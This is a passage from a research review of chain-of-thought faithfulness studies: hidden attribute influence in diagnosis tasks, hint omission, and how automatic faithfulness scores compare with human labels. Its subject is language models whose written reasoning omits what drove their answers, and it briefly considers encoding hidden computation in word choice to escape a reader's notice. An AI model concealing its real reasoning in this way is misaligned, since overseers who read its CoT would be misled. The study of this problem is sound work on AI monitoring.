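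On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the model needed its CoT. An entry on whether the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, was in question influenced at least 24%. The CoTs almost never used either attribute, so both scores were close to zero. On the interview task, the CoTs also clearly understated the influence of age and sex. Two other attributes, a family history of anaemia and the host city of the Games, had scores below 1, but not by a statistically significant amount.

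The judge model had to distinguish using a patient's details from repeating them, because models often copy out all the details before they start to reason. A CoT that opened with "a 61-year-old male" and never mentioned his sex again did not count as using it. The judge agreed with the researchers on 93% to 95% of 498 labels. For each attribute with a low score, the researchers also read ten CoTs that the judge had marked as not using it, and agreed with the judge every time.

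The experiment doesn't distinguish between several possible explanations. The attribute may subtly bias the written calculation. The model may use it implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges to men and women without saying so. Or the model may reason about the attribute internally without writing that down. An overseer would interpret these very differently. For example, a doctor who reads a blood test against the normal range for men isn't hiding anything, even if her notes don't mention the range.

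### Could the attribute have acted separately from the CoT?

Even if the model needs its CoT to reach the diagnosis, it might take the patient's sex into account only in the single pass that produces the answer, which would be Level 1. Bürger and colleagues tested this by adding the attribute late.

The researchers took CoTs written without the attribute, made the model answer at 20 points in each one, and found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. At that point they added the attribute to the prompt but left the model's stored internal state for the CoT unchanged, so the model had only one forward pass to use the new information. If one pass were enough, the probability of the target answer should have risen by about as much as it does when the attribute is in the prompt from the start.

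It rose by only about 7% of that amount for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. When the researchers kept the CoT text but let the model process it again with the attribute in view, the figures were 8% and 22%. They conclude that most of the influence acts through the computation the model does while writing, which puts these omissions at Level 2 or higher.

This part of the evidence is thinner, covering 13 patients for sex and 14 for thyroxine, all with the same diagnosis. The result also depends on where the attribute is added. At the chosen point the model's answer is by definition already settled, so adding a fact there may have little effect, even if one pass would have been enough to take it into account shortly before. No test point is perfect, because earlier in the CoT the necessary calculation isn't finished, and near the end the text usually states the answer outright.

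### How secure is the finding?

The measured influence is real, but whether a good explanation should mention it is a matter of judgment. Bürger and colleagues assume that an attribute with a substantial, systematic effect is a key factor in the answer, but acknowledge that it might only change the answer in close cases. For example, in the sample prompts for one diagnosis, the thyroxine entry reads "The patient does not have a query about thyroxine use." Few readers would expect a diagnosis to discuss it, although deleting such sentences made the model less accurate.

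The score also doesn't fall when a model mentions too much. A model that listed every attribute as influential in every CoT would get a perfect score, even though its CoTs would be useless.

The claim that the model needed its CoT rests on one way of forcing an answer, with no solved examples and no filler. Greenblatt, and Baherwani and colleagues, found that both additions can raise no-CoT accuracy considerably in some models. Random guessing among 10 thyroid conditions would be right 10% of the time, so a probability below 1% for the correct diagnosis means that the model strongly favours some other diagnosis when it answers at once. It may be unable to work out the right one without writing, or it may tend to give a common diagnosis when it can't reason first. A better prompt might move some cases back to Level 0, where the CoT could be a justification for an answer the model already had,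 though the CoTs would still have left out the attribute.

The largest of the four models had 31 billion parameters, because the experiments took so much computing (about 5,000 hours on data-centre chips). The tasks were all harmless and gave the models no reason to conceal anything. So the study is good evidence that a necessary CoT can omit an influence, but it doesn't show how often this happens in the largest models, or whether it would happen when they misbehave.

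Bürger and colleagues expect CoTs to become reliable again at Level 3 if the number of passes is large enough, but they didn't test this. They also point out that a model could in principle use those passes to work on the attribute while it writes about something else. The filler experiments by Baherwani and colleagues provide some support for this, since nobody could follow the extra arithmetic by reading the filler. But to hide a long serial calculation, a model would have to encode its intermediate results in the words it chose.

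### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava would describe many such CoTs as incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text has to compress the computation behind it. They tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on easy question sets, including ARC Easy. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the CoTs didn't mention it. They then put these supposedly unfaithful CoTs through two other tests. The first replaced the CoT with "..." and counted it as faithful if the answer changed, which happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% in one. The second was the unlearning method of Tutek and colleagues, which makes a model forget one step at a time. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the CoTs that this method could evaluate counted as faithful. Gemma-3-4B did comparatively well on the first test and badly on the second.

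These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, and the argument then leads it to answer B. The model used its CoT, so replacing it with dots might well change the answer. But while the CoT shows the argument that led to the answer, it doesn't reveal that the hint prompted that argument.

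If the models leave out hints because they compress their reasoning, some of their other attempts at the same question should mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 CoTs per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* mentions the hint. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, the chance was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in black squares that marked the correct options in the examples.

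This is weaker support than the 90% suggests. If every CoT has the same chance of mentioning the hint, a 13% chance is enough to produce at least one mention in 16 attempts 90% of the time. At that rate, the model can disclose the hint, but an overseer who reads only the CoT behind an actual answer would usually not see it. The compression argument also doesn't explain why the model leaves the metadata hint out of nearly all its CoTs, since that hint is just as short to mention.

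An omission can be harmful even if we call the explanation merely incomplete. A summary can leave out many small influences and still be good, but if it leaves out something that decided a fifth of the answers, a reader who uses it to predict what the model will do with the next patient may be wrong.

### Do perturbation scores agree with human readers?

Another way to assess the tests is to compare them with people's judgments of individual CoTs. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,000 CoTs from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Two annotators labelled each CoT as faithful or unfaithful, whether or not its answer was right.

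Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared several automatic measures with the 1,303 CoTs that have complete labels in the public release. One of the measures is a removal test that deletes a single step at a time. If the CoT *C* has *T* steps and *a* is the model's answer, the score is

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|P(a\mid C)-P(a\mid C\text{ without step }i)\right|$$

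A high score means that the answer depends on many of the steps, which researchers usually take as a sign of faithfulness.

They report the agreement as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the measure rates a randomly chosen unfaithful CoT as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. A perfect measure scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a measure that usually rates the faithful CoT as more suspicious scores below 0.5.

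The step-removal score got 0.349 on 633 CoTs by Llama and Qwen, the two models for which the benchmark includes the score. The CoTs that people considered unfaithful tended to depend more on their steps than the others did. The table gives the number of CoTs with each label in the whole release and the average step-removal score for those that have one.

| Answer | Human label | Number of CoTs | Average step-removal score |
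|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | 682 | 0.230 |
| Right | Unfaithful | 107 | 0.405 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 281 | 0.371 |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | 233 | 0.397 |

The CoTs that look best, with a right answer and sound reasoning, score lowest. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem works out the missing step again, while one that has built an argument around a fixed answer can't recover. In this report's terms, the score measures how much the model needs its written reasoning. Bentham and colleagues had found a similar link with accuracy across whole models, and these results show it for individual CoTs.

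The reversal also appeared with CoTs that didn't depend on the annotators. Angdembay and colleagues took problems that Llama and Qwen had got wrong, added a hint to the right answer, and kept the CoTs that reached it without mentioning the hint. They compared these with CoTs for problems the models had solved unaided. The AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

But this comparison is not fully independent. The models could already solve the problems in the second group, so deleting a step was bound to matter less there, as the paper acknowledges. Llama also solved 59% of its hinted problems when it tried them once more without the hint, so many of the answers that seemed to come from the hint may have been ordinary variation between attempts.

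### Why wrong answers are the hardest to judge

When Angdembay and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones, the automatic measures no longer worked on the wrong ones. The table reverses two measures, so a high score on either counts as suspicious.

| Measure | AUROC, right answers | AUROC, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal (turned round) | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| How much the answer shifts as the CoT grows (turned round) | 0.659 | 0.481 |
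| Whether each step follows from the question and earlier steps | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 0.830 | 0.679 |

On wrong answers, only the judge was clearly better than chance. The samples are small, so the other measures could still be modestly better than chance; for step removal, the 95% interval reaches 0.598. On right answers, checking whether each step follows did no better than counting the steps, and its advantage over chance disappeared after adjusting for length.

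Answer correctness, with an AUROC of 0.696, predicted the human label about as well as any of these measures except the judge. Of the 340 CoTs labelled unfaithful, 233 (69%) had led to wrong answers. That share is uncertain, because an earlier version of the labels, described in Shen and colleagues' paper, gives 52%.

This is awkward for tests on hard problems, because models make more mistakes near the limit of their ability. In the public release, annotators labelled 45% of the CoTs with wrong answers unfaithful, against 14% of those with right answers. If these rates hold at every level of difficulty, about a quarter of a model's unfaithful CoTs would end in a wrong answer on problems it solves 90% of the time, and more than four fifths would on problems it solves 40% of the time. A researcher who keeps only right answers, as many corruption studies do, would therefore leave out most of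 the unfaithful CoTs on the harder problems. A researcher who also keeps wrong answers would have no automatic score that could identify the unfaithful CoTs.

A judge such as GPT-4o mini may help in mathematics. On AQuA, its AUROC was 0.905 for right answers and 0.880 for wrong ones, while on TruthfulQA it fell from 0.724 for right answers to 0.604 for wrong ones. A probe of Llama's internal state also separated faithful from unfaithful wrong answers to some extent (AUROC about 0.67), but the researchers found no clear signal of this kind in Qwen.

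### Are CoTs less faithful on harder problems?

Shen and colleagues report that unfaithful chains of thought are more common on very easy and very hard problems than on those of medium difficulty. On LogiQA, 18% were unfaithful for very easy problems and 38% for very hard ones. They explain that the model tends to justify an answer it already has on trivial problems, and skips steps or contradicts itself on hard ones.

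The explanation for easy problems fits the results of removal tests on them. The high rate on hard problems is harder to interpret because models also get more of them wrong. With the same two rates as above, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 40% would by itself raise the unfaithful share from 17% to 33%. The labels also don't identify which problems the models could have solved without a CoT, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning is more or less faithful when the models need it.

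The benchmark gives some support to corruption tests. Shen and colleagues measured how well several tests agreed with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Questions and model | Adding mistakes | Removing steps | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| AQuA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
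| AQuA, GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| AQuA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.45 |
| LogiQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.46 |
| LogiQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| LogiQA, GPT-4o mini | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| LogiQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.30 |

Tests that add mistakes to the reasoning agreed with the labels better than tests that remove steps in all eight rows, and in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set in the full results. The gap is small in some combinations, and the agreement is mostly weak. Shen and colleagues think that altering a step is informative only if the answer depends on that step. They think this is more often the case in algebra than in questions of fact.

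### What can human labels establish?

All these comparisons treat the labels as true, but the annotators saw only the text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they use visible signs of unfaithfulness as a substitute for the model's internal reasoning. The two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, though this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Their agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, but it doesn't show that those criteria match what happened inside the model.

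Some of the signs that a model isn't using its written reasoning are convincing. In one example, the model has to complete the name of a man called "Bernie". It works out that the answer must start with "Bernie" but then chooses "Goetz", so that step did not lead it to its answer.

Other labels are harder to accept. One question asks what the word "coma" originally stood for. The model writes that it comes from a Greek word for deep sleep, concludes that it isn't an abbreviation, and chooses the correct option. The annotators labelled this CoT unfaithful because it supposedly overturns its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the earlier steps support the conclusion.

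The most common sign of unfaithfulness, at 24%, was a skipped step. A model that does a step internally without writing it down has given an incomplete account, but what it did write may be accurate. The disagreement over hints is the same. If annotators count gaps as unfaithful and Zaman and Srivastava count them as compression, no score can match both judgments.

The annotators may also have been harsher on CoTs whose answers they knew to be wrong. Angdembay and colleagues raise this possibility and accept that the 69% may partly reflect how people labelled the data. This bias could also explain part of the judge's success, because a language model that reads the same text as the annotators and is told to look for similar signs can reproduce their labels without detecting anything about how the tested model reached its answer.
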